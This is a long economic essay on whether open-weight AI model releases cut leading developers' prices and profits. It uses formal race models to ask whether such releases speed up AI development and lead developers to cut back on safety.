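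Goodwill among researchers seems to be a weaker motive, since few of them use either company's open models as their main model. OpenAI can also seek that goodwill through its closed models. In July 2026, it offered 100,000 academics free access to the most advanced ones.

### Does a leader undercut itself?

Releasing a free model reduces what a leader can charge for its paid model only if the free model is better or cheaper to run than those already available. In the earlier example of routine work, the leader could charge up to $4.20 per million tokens, which is the hosts' price of $1.20 plus a quality premium of $3. Suppose the leader releases a free model that is worth $1 more to buyers than the rival's and costs the same to host. Its paid model is then worth only $2 more than the best free one, so it can charge at most $3.20. With a serving cost of $2, its margin falls from $2.20 to $1.20.

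Intel faced the same problem with the Celeron. A free model has to be better than the rival's to attract users, but a better one also lowers the price the leader can charge for its own paid models. The risk is greatest with customers who refuse to use Chinese models. They had fewer good free alternatives in August 2025, so OpenAI could earn the most from them. OpenAI limited its losses by releasing open equivalents of o3-mini and o4-mini just before it replaced them with GPT-5. By late 2026, these customers could also use strong open models from Meta, Amazon and Mistral, so another open release would probably cost OpenAI less than the first.

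A free model from OpenAI also hurts other leading AI companies. It limits what Anthropic can charge for its cheaper models, and Anthropic gets none of the customers who later upgrade from gpt-oss to a paid model. OpenAI may have welcomed this, but it has not mentioned it in anything it has published.

### Would laggards stop releasing?

A good free model from a leader takes users from a laggard's open model and limits how much that model can weaken the leader. In the earlier example, a laggard gave up $300 million in licence revenue to gain $180 million from adoption and $200 million from weakening the leader. Suppose the leader's free model cuts those gains to $90 million and $50 million, making release worth $140 million. If licences would still bring in $200 million, the laggard should sell its model instead. But customers who can get the leader's model for free have less reason to pay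 for the laggard's. If licence revenue falls to $100 million, the laggard should still release its model.

The American releases did not discourage Chinese developers from publishing open models. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, six months after gpt-oss, in sizes from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters. By Lambert and Brand's count, people downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times that month, more than twice the total for the next eight developers combined. Alibaba has withheld some of its largest models since September 2025, but it still publishes small ones, which face the most competition from Gemma and gpt-oss. If the American releases had been driving Chinese developers away from openness, Alibaba would more likely have withheld its small models and kept publishing its largest.

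Among the most capable models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had no free American equivalent. To take away the advantages Moonshot gets from publishing it, OpenAI or Google would have to release a model at least as good, which would mean giving away something close to the models they sell.

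## Have open models reduced the leaders' profits?

AI of any given ability has become far cheaper since 2024, partly because of open models. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both had record revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and in the first half of the year Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing that served its customers. If open models have hurt the leaders financially so far, they have done so mostly by slowing their growth, and nobody can directly observe how much the leaders would have grown otherwise.

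### What open and closed models cost

The widest price gaps come from comparing very different models. The Los Angeles Times article *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* reports that, in tests by Artificial Analysis, one complex workload cost $0.03 on DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 on Claude Fable 5. But V4 Flash is a budget model and Fable is the top of Anthropic's range, so V4 Flash isn't a substitute for buyers who need Fable's better answers.

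The list prices that Outlook Business collected in September 2026 show how much open models differ among themselves:

| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost per test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (off-peak) | Open | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | $2 | $10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 | $15 | About $2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $4 | $20 | $1.99 |

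V4.1 Flash costs one-seventeenth as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol by Artificial Analysis's blended price measure, but about one-seventh as much per task, probably because it uses more tokens to do the same work. Kimi K3 costs more per token than Claude Sonnet 5, so it puts little pressure on that model's price unless it does the work better.

### Why the leaders cut their own prices

OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July 2026, the same month Moonshot released Kimi K3. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* presents both cuts as a result of products becoming alike. Even after the cut, Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much as Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

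OpenAI would have had a reason to cut prices in July even if nobody had released open models, because it was also losing to a closed competitor. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company cut the prices of its latest models to win market share while it chased Anthropic's lead in sales to businesses. Meta was also undercutting both companies that summer with a model that was closed at the time.

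Longer price records have the same problem. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, with a statistically significant change in the trend in May 2024. It interprets the change as the point when competition replaced better technology as the main cause of price cuts. But DeepSeek released its cheap open model V2 that month and OpenAI released its closed model GPT-4o, so the date doesn't show whether the competition came from open or closed models.

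The study also calculates a standard index of market concentration, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and falls as sales spread across more firms. The index dropped from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly the change from two equal-sized firms to five. Buyers had more choice, though some of it came from closed developers.

Falling prices for a given level of ability also overstate the leaders' losses, because most of their customers have moved to better models. Hürriyet Daily News cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. But more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, so the company was selling very little at that fixed level of performance.

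### Revenue

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic, for example, multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | $6 billion (company figure) | $1 billion (press report) |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion (company figure) | $9 billion (analysts' report) |
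| May 2026 | – | $47 billion (press report) |
| July 2026 | – | Over $65 billion (unconfirmed) |
| End of September 2026 | $50 billion (unconfirmed) | $68 billion (four times quarterly revenue) |

ServerNews' *Мощность ИИ ЦОД OpenAI утроилась в 2025 году, достигнув 1,9 ГВт* reports that OpenAI published its first two figures. The latest figure comes from unnamed people who told Bloomberg what OpenAI had told its investors. World Journal's *OpenAI單季營收首破100億美元 虧損率有收斂跡象* adds that the company declined to comment. Anthropic's figures come, in order, from Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*; Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*; Fortune; and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX’s IPO Crown*.

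The last Anthropic figure has firmer support. In October 2026 the company published a prospectus, the document American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. An amended version listed third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale, while OpenAI in some cases counts only its own share (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). This makes a big difference because 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Grandhi, *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, 2026).

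Still, both companies have grown enormously, and Anthropic has far exceeded its own plans. In 2025 it hoped for revenue of $15.2 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. It took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Open models may still have hurt both companies, but growth in demand far outweighed any harm.

### Margins

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying to serve customers. Anthropic's was minus 94% in 2024, and in 2025 the company planned to reach 77% by 2028. The margin was already about 85% in the first half of 2026, when the company took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on computing for paying customers. Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook had estimated the margin at 44%.

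If free models had pushed Anthropic's prices down to its serving costs, that margin would be close to zero. But at most only part of the margin is rent. OnlyCFO points out that Anthropic counts developing new models as research, not as a cost of sales, although most of its revenue depends on models a few months old. Counting half of the research budget as a cost of sales, a share that OnlyCFO calls arbitrary, reduces the margin to 55.5%. One of the newsletter's readers adds that the fees Anthropic pays cloud companies for selling Claude, which rose by $2.7 billion in the half-year, are in its marketing budget. After all operating expenses, Anthropic lost about four cents on each dollar of revenue.

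Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Its revenue rose by more than $5 billion between the two quarters, so the loss came from higher spending. The filings imply that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. That total combines training and serving costs, so it could hide some fall in the gross margin.

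OpenAI's margins are harder to establish because leaked figures conflict on whether they rose or fell. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the company's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. The accounts described in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* imply that it rose from 28% to 43%. The two sets of figures probably count some costs differently, such as the cost of serving free ChatGPT users.

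Even the report of a falling margin attributes the fall to expensive computing capacity, which OpenAI had to buy at short notice because demand exceeded its expectations, rather than to cheap competitors. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin had improved from minus 150% to minus 109% in three months, but the company was still losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

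### When lower prices take no rent

Anthropic's margin could rise while prices fell because serving costs fell faster. OpenAI says it has reduced its serving cost to less than $1 per million tokens, partly by running finished models on cheaper hardware than it uses for training. Better model designs also lower serving costs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, has 552 billion parameters but uses 8 billion of them to process each token of input and 16 billion for each token of output.

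Suppose a developer charges $10 for a quantity of tokens that costs $8 to serve. Better chips and software then cut the cost to $1.20, and the developer lowers its price to $8. Its margin still rises from $2 to $6.80. Without competitors, though, it might have kept the price at $10 and earned $8.80. In that case, competition cost it $2 even though its margin more than tripled.

Likewise, the leaders' rents may be much larger than in 2024 but still smaller than they would have been without open models. Competition from other closed developers may also explain the missing $2. Hürriyet Daily News notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long, and that turnover alone would have prevented any of the three companies from keeping all its savings.

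### How much business has moved?

Open models have taken over much more of the work than of the money. At Vercel, a platform that passes software developers' requests to various models, open models processed 13% of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customers' spending there. The work that moved was evidently the cheap, high-volume kind, where most of the damage occurred in the price-ceiling example.

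Taboga reports Nagle and Yue's estimate that, in 2025, switching from closed models to cheaper open ones would have been worth about $25 billion a year to the world economy. Most of that would have come out of closed developers' revenue, so the estimate measures how much open models could have taken from them but hadn't. It assumes that other users behave like OpenRouter's customers.

The leading American laboratories' share of OpenRouter's traffic had fallen to 23% by July 2026, but this probably exaggerates their losses. The marketplace is small, its customers like to switch, and its data exclude ChatGPT subscribers. OpenRouter also measures traffic in tokens, so a wordy model like Kimi K3 seems more popular than a concise one that did the same work. However, the data also exclude companies that run open models on their own computers, which makes the leaders' losses look smaller.

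Using an open model doesn't always take business from a leader. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025), which also used OpenRouter data, found that some new models mostly took users from existing ones, while others mostly brought in new users. Many applications used several models at once. Dermot McGrath, a consultant in Shanghai, told the Los Angeles Times that he has Claude Code plan his research on hundreds of companies and DeepSeek carry it out. If he couldn't have afforded to do all of it with Claude, DeepSeek's low price may even have brought Anthropic some business.

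Studies of OpenRouter disagree about how much price matters. *State of AI* found almost no relationship between models' cost and their use, and concluded that leaders keep their pricing power for important work. But better models tend to cost more, which can hide buyers' sensitivity to price in a comparison across models. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at price changes for the same model, and found that hosts' customers do respond to price. Customers who give price little weight when choosing between Claude and DeepSeek may therefore still compare prices closely when choosing a host for DeepSeek.

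### What investors expected

Technology companies' share prices fell after the releases of both R1 and Kimi K3. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint attributes the July 2026 falls to fears that new developers would vastly undercut what OpenAI and Anthropic could charge. Neither company was publicly traded at the time, so the losses fell on investors in other technology companies.

These falls are evidence of what investors expected, and the fear that followed R1 proved at least premature. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's run rate had more than tripled and Anthropic's had grown about ninefold. In mid-August 2026, a few weeks after the release of Kimi K3, Anthropic's shareholders were discussing a $2 trillion valuation. The expected valuation fell to around $1.3 trillion when the company's growth slowed. Anthropic listed in November at about $1.5 trillion and ended its first day worth about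 $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

Investors evidently did not expect open models to wipe out Anthropic's profits, but they might have paid even more for their shares if those models hadn't existed. Kai-Fu Lee, whose company 01.ai sells services based on open models, told the Los Angeles Times that without Chinese open models, OpenAI and Anthropic would be "laughing all the way to the bank". He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in saying so.

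### Lost rents or slower growth?

No public data show that the leaders' monopoly profits have fallen. It is more plausible that open models have slowed the leaders' growth, and Anthropic's third quarter is the closest example. Its revenue grew by about 47%, compared with 144% the quarter before. The July run rate of $65 billion, if correct, is about $5.4 billion a month. Revenue averaged only $5.65 billion a month over the quarter, so growth must have nearly stopped soon after Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max appeared.

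However, Anthropic had other problems in those months. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on users preferring OpenAI's models and on the rules about storing customer data that came with Fable. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code was nearing its limit.

In August Anthropic also cut off users who had been breaking its rules. They had supplied roughly $2 billion, or 5% to 7% of its revenue for the first nine months of the year, and losing them cost it about $250 million a month. OnlyCFO thinks most of them were companies using Claude's answers to train their own models. If some of those companies publish their models' weights, then open developers were paying Anthropic while they worked on replacements for its product.

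OpenAI's results are also evidence against the idea that open models caused the slowdown. Its revenue rose by almost 50% in the same quarter, and World Journal describes its growth as picking up. If free models had been drawing customers away from all the leaders, OpenAI's growth should have slowed too. But OpenAI grew partly by cutting prices, and it might have cut them less if free models hadn't been available.

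Figures like these could hide a fairly large loss. Suppose that without open models Anthropic's revenue would have grown by 60% in the third quarter. It would have taken in $18.5 billion, about $1.5 billion more than it did. At an 85% gross margin, open models would have reduced its gross profit by about $1.3 billion in a quarter of record revenue. Nobody knows whether 60% is the right figure. Anthropic could estimate this by comparing its sales for work that open models do well, such as translation, with its sales for work they do badly, before and after each major open release, but outsiders don't have that information.

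The leaders could also lose profits later. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", which either open or closed competitors could cause. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, and Anthropic's list runs to 94 pages, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic expects this to happen. But the company would have trouble adjusting if it did. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, note that many customers can reduce their spending at any time, while Anthropic must pay for much of its computing whether it uses it or not.

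Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told Hürriyet Daily News that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its current pace. But profits could still fall. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents to serve each dollar's worth of usage. After a 90% price cut, it would charge 10 cents for the same usage and lose money on it unless the cost of serving it had fallen by at least a third.

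## In models of races, what do a smaller prize and a narrower gap do?

An open release can shrink what a leading developer gains from being ahead and narrow the gap between it and its rivals. In most formal models, competitors try less hard when the prize is smaller and harder when the gap is narrower, so the net effect on effort depends on how large each change is.

### A contest between a leader and a laggard

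Economists often model races with a contest named after Gordon Tullock, in which extra effort improves a competitor's chances but never guarantees a win. Let x be the leader's effort and y the laggard's, where effort means useful research. Each wins with probability equal to its share of the total, so the leader's chance is x/(x + y). The winner gets a prize worth V. A unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the laggard g, which is more than 1 if the laggard has fewer chips or less experience. Their expected profits are

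leader: V × x/(x + y) − x

laggard: V × y/(x + y) − g × y.

Each adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. For the leader, that happens when V × y/(x + y)² = 1, and for the laggard when V × x/(x + y)² = g. Dividing the second equation by the first gives x = g × y, so the leader does g times as much research. Substituting this back gives

leader's effort = V × g/(1 + g)²

laggard's effort = V/(1 + g)².

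If research costs the laggard four times as much, the leader's effort is 0.16V and the laggard's is 0.04V, where V is the prize. If a release then lets the laggard work as cheaply as the leader, both choose 0.25V. With a prize of $10 billion, the leader's spending rises from $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion. The prize would have to fall by more than 36%, to below $6.4 billion, for the leader to spend less than it did before the release.

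| Laggard's cost before the release (g) | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Cut in the prize that would slow the leader | Cut that would slow the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16V | 0.04V | Over 36% | Over 84% |
| 2 | 0.22V | 0.11V | Over 11% | Over 56% |
| 1.5 | 0.24V | 0.16V | Over 4% | Over 36% |

The last two columns assume that the release closes the gap completely. A smaller prize slows the leader most easily when the two developers were already close, because closing a small gap adds little to the competition. Open models were only about four months behind for most of 2026, but this doesn't show that g is low in AI, because a developer can keep up cheaply by copying known methods and still find it very expensive to overtake.

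The leader can lose most of its profit while speeding up. When the gap closes from g = 4 and the prize stays at $10 billion, the leader spends more and its expected profit falls from $6.4 billion to $2.5 billion. A fall in profits therefore doesn't prove that a race has slowed.

The 36% figure also depends on how much luck affects the outcome. If the odds depend on the square root of each competitor's effort, so that extra effort counts for less, closing the same gap raises the leader's effort only from 0.11V to 0.125V. An 11% smaller prize would then cancel the increase.

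The gap can matter more in other contests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each race or pause, with separate terms for the frontrunner's lead and the winner's advantage. The figures here use the paper's assumed level of safety for a country that races and a fairly low level of technological uncertainty (0.1 in its notation). A country with a 90% chance of winning if both pause can raise that to about 98% by racing alone. If the two are level, racing alone raises a country's chance from 50% to 82%. The winner's advantage would have to shrink by about three quarters for racing alone to offer as little in the close contest as in the unequal one.

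### Whose gap does a release close?

A laggard that publishes its weights doesn't automatically get closer to the leader, because it already had the model. It may gain from improvements others make to the model, but developers further behind can gain more, since they can build on it instead of starting from nothing. The leader can also learn from the release, as American laboratories could from DeepSeek's papers, and this might widen its lead over the laggard.

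If a release creates new competitors, the leader may slow down while the race as a whole speeds up. When n equally capable developers compete, each puts in V × (n − 1)/n². Starting again from the leader with one much weaker rival (g = 4), the results are:

| Competitors | Leader's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| A leader and one weak rival | 0.16V | 0.20V |
| Two equals | 0.25V | 0.50V |
| Three equals | 0.22V | 0.67V |
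| Five equals | 0.16V | 0.80V |
| Six equals | 0.14V | 0.83V |

With six equals, the leader does less research than against one weak rival, because its own effort has less influence on who wins. But total effort is about four times as high. With only two equals, the prize would have to fall by 60% to bring total effort back to its original level.

Few of the people who download a model could seriously compete for the lead, since they would still have to pay for frontier training. A free model can also reduce the number of competitors, as in Habibi's analysis, where smaller companies no longer find it worthwhile to develop their own.

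### What counts as the prize

So far V has been a single number, but a release can reduce a leader's total profit while raising the reward for pulling ahead. In the earlier pricing example, a free model cut the leader's margin on routine work from $13 to $2.20 per million tokens but left the margin on hard work at $13.

Suppose the leader improves its model so that customers bring it more work that the free model can't do. Before the release, moving one percentage point of demand from routine to hard work earned the leader nothing, because both paid $13. After the release, the same shift earns an extra $10.80 per million tokens moved, or $0.108 per million tokens of total demand. For a leader that handles 1,000 trillion tokens a year, each point is worth $108 million a year.

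"Nothing" is a simplification, because a better model might also have attracted new customers or justified a higher price before the release. Still, the free model gives the leader an extra reason to improve, since the leader now earns very little from any work the free model does just as well.

That reward lasts only until the next free model catches up. At this volume, a percentage point is worth $9 million a month, or $36 million if the free model takes four months to catch up and $18 million if it takes two. If gaining the point costs $25 million in research, the leader profits from it at four months but loses money at two. A single open release might therefore make the leader hurry, while a rapid series of them could make hurrying unprofitable.

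In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) similarly distinguishes a laboratory's total profit from its reward for winning. In Gan's model, three laboratories are approaching AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each receives a basic value if all goes well, whoever is ahead, and one also wins a bonus for commercial leadership. In the main version, the bonus is three times the basic value, and each laboratory puts 50% of its computing power into making its models more capable.

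Gan's results for other prize sizes imply that the effect of a release depends heavily on which part of the profits it takes away. If the bonus shrinks to a third of its size, research falls to about 8% of computing power. But if the basic value shrinks to a third and the bonus stays the same, research rises to 95%, the most the model allows. Cutting both in the same proportion leaves research's share unchanged.

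A free model that takes over routine work mostly reduces profits that any leading laboratory could earn, which are closer to the basic value than to the bonus. A free model that quickly matches each new flagship also reduces the bonus. In Gan's model, laboratories earn nothing from customers during the race and don't fund research from profits, so it can't show what happens when a laboratory runs short of money.

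### Limits on what lower prices can do

A leader can respond to a narrower gap only if it can afford to. In the contest with a $10 billion prize, the leader spends $1.6 billion before the gap closes and would like to spend $2.5 billion afterward. If it had only $2 billion, it would spend all of it, which is still more than before. A shortage of money would slow this leader only if it had less than $1.6 billion left, and investors may lend or invest more if they expect it to win.

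Financial pressure on one company also has limited effect if its rivals still have money. In Gan's model, when one laboratory's research is held at 5% of its computing power, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 44%.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a rule pushing every developer towards openness could slow progress by reducing the monopoly profits that pay for research. He thinks one developer's decision to be more open is more likely to speed progress, because others can use its work while keeping theirs secret. But Bostrom also cites a growth model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which a philanthropist's free inventions can drive out so much commercial research that overall growth falls. A laggard that gives away models to hurt the leader has a different motive from the philanthropist, but it could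 also reduce the leader's research.

Price cuts can't reduce the military or political parts of the prize. Suppose only $3 billion of the $10 billion prize is commercial and the rest is what a government would pay for a military advantage. Even if open models destroyed all the commercial value, $7 billion would remain, more than the $6.4 billion needed to keep the leader at its original effort when the gap closes from g = 4. In that example, no price cut can slow the leader if less than 36% of the prize is commercial.

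Some developers also highly value things that don't depend on today's prices. For instance, a free chatbot doesn't make artificial general intelligence much less attractive to Liang Wenfeng.

### A shorter lead leaves less room for caution

A company can spend more on research without becoming careless, so the effect of a release on safety needs a separate model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first AI, which will be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so more safety lowers its score, and the team with the highest score wins.

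The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Since e is how much more a team gets from its own success than from a rival's, it plays the same role as the prize.

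Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader takes as much care as it can without making a challenge worthwhile, so its safety is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, its safety is 0.5. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2, but it can expect the same payoff from losing (0.5 × 0.4).

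If a release halves the lead to 0.15, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Enmity would also have to halve to restore the original safety. If the release closes the gap entirely, the leader takes no precautions, no matter how small the prize is.

That extreme result depends on the higher score always winning. If luck also mattered, a tied team could keep some precautions and still have a chance of winning. The only gap that affects the result is the one between the top two teams. When OpenAI or Anthropic leads, another closed laboratory is often close behind, and an open model in third place wouldn't narrow the gap between those two.

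An open release also gives competitors information, because anyone can test the model. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
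| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but AI developers already know quite a lot about their own models, so the last two columns are the more useful comparison. There, extra information does no harm and sometimes helps. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain why information can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In their model, sharing information about everyone's capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own, unless a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

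The assumption of a single finish line fits AI poorly, because developers launch one AI model after another and a company that loses this year can come back next year. This model of a race also leaves out the risk that a rushed, unsafe product will drive away customers.

### Why a leader might need time

Bostrom argues informally that some safety work may be possible only once an advanced system is nearly finished. If that work takes six months, a developer with a shorter lead can't do it without losing the lead. If open models were four months behind, a leader that paused for six months would end up two months behind a free model, assuming open developers could keep progressing without new closed models to learn from.

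A large lead also lets a developer accept a safer but less effective system. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer could use the safe one for a while if nobody else was close, but not if several rivals had nearly the same technology.

Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as practicable, which would help rivals build the next model as well as run existing ones. Releasing only the weights should therefore narrow the gap less than his argument assumes. He also points out that what developers publish long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread by the time it matters even if they hadn't published it.

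On the other hand, openness could make developers less anxious to win. A company that expects to share in the benefits of advanced AI even when a rival builds it has less reason to put speed before safety, which means lower enmity in the previous model. But Bostrom notes that a reversible policy of openness isn't a credible promise to share. Meta and Alibaba have both published strong models and later kept better ones closed, so a rival would be unwise to rely on either company for access to a decisive system.

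A leader could also use its knowledge to bargain for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader shares other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for leading are high, whether the deal can hold depends partly on the gap between them. If the laggard can get similar discoveries from someone else's open release, the leader has less to offer.

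### When a close race can be safer

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a laggard never builds the winning AI if everyone knows everyone's capabilities. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race in which a laggard can use a dangerous technology before its rival does. Two states advance through three levels of knowledge at random times. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. The technology is safe at the highest level of knowledge, which gives both states a reason to wait.

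In one set of examples, a state has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys the most powerful version of a technology it can build. The chance falls to 1% if it deploys a weaker version than it knows how to build. A laggard that catches up can therefore use the same technology as before with much less risk.

The effect of narrowing the gap depends on enmity and on how well the laggard's cruder technology works:

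- If both are high, the laggard gambles while it is behind. Catching up makes the race safer.
- If either is low, but not so low that both states wait, the laggard holds back until it catches up. Closing the gap makes the race more dangerous.
- If enmity is very low, neither state takes any risk before the technology is safe.

An open release could increase or reduce the danger. It might give a hopeless laggard just enough ability to gamble, or it might let a frustrated laggard catch up, so that it no longer has a reason to gamble. Stafford and colleagues recognise both possibilities when they discuss a more open world. They also suspect that more competitors would add to the risk, because each would have less hope of winning by waiting.

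Sharing safety techniques doesn't always help either. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each deployment carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. If the risk is above about 20%, both wait. A small improvement in safety can thus raise the overall risk of the race, though larger improvements lower it again, because the small improvement leads the states to deploy a version they would otherwise have avoided.

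These results concern deployment, not research spending. Knowledge in the model grows at a fixed rate and at no cost, so a release that cut a leader's profits would not change how fast the leader learned. The assumption that one competitor wins decisively also fits military technology better than a market in which customers use several AI models at once.

Some models can't be used to study the effect of a narrower gap because they include no gap between the players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate.

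Experiments provide some evidence that being behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their unsafe choices reflected early habits, their opponents' choices and a fear of falling behind, not just a taste for risk. In a similar game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a player gains 1 unit of progress from a safe round and 1.5 from an unsafe one. After nine rounds, a player who always chose unsafe development is 4.5 units ahead of one who always chose safe development, but may lose everything at the end. The rival isn't harmed by that loss, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

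### Attackers, defenders and public weights

A release also affects safety outside the race, by changing what attackers and defenders can do with a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) is about a laboratory that has already built a dangerous model and must decide who can use it. Well-funded attackers may be able to steal a similar model or train one on the original's answers. In the baseline example, they need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, while ordinary defenders need 1.43 years.

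On these figures, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute after a year. An immediate release would therefore help more defenders than sophisticated attackers. But it would also help casual attackers, who would otherwise have almost no access. Commey considers four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

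*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) favours delaying public release in its model of software flaws. When a new AI model is public from the start, attackers and defenders improve together and neither gets ahead. A delay that gives defenders a temporary lead provides better protection. Neither of these models includes a race to build the next system, so a release that looks good in them could still make developers hurry.

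### If every developer published everything

The strongest argument for openness in a race comes from Gan's model, in which three laboratories share the risk of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI. More time for safety research reduces that risk. A laboratory that hurries gets all the benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the extra danger. It also improves its odds of winning the bonus.

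A racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if that month reduces the total risk by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount for waiting, κ is how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the bonus's share of the industry's total value. Risk here means cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger of each month and isn't the same as a percentage chance of catastrophe. In the main example, the sum is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%.

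In the ideal form of open source, every laboratory publishes its findings about capabilities immediately. Nobody can get ahead, so speed no longer improves anyone's odds. Each laboratory's research also moves all of them forward, so each takes into account all the danger it adds. The required reduction falls to r, or 0.25%, the same as if they had agreed on a common pace. The period of fastest development then lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

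A laggard's release falls far short of this ideal. Gan notes that delaying publication gives the publishing lab a head start again, that keeping research private restores the reward for speed, and that findings also reach foreign rivals. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish weights after they finish a model, and the leaders keep their best work private, so the leader can still get ahead and its research doesn't automatically help everyone else.

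If a release brings another laboratory to the frontier without making the leaders publish anything, each laboratory speeds up in Gan's model, whereas adding a third equal in the Tullock contest made each slow down. With two laboratories, each puts 11% of its computing power into research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%. Gan's laboratories pay nothing for research, so expense doesn't discourage them, and each takes into account a smaller share of the danger as their number grows. If the danger from each laboratory stays fixed instead, they may do less research as more join, but total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

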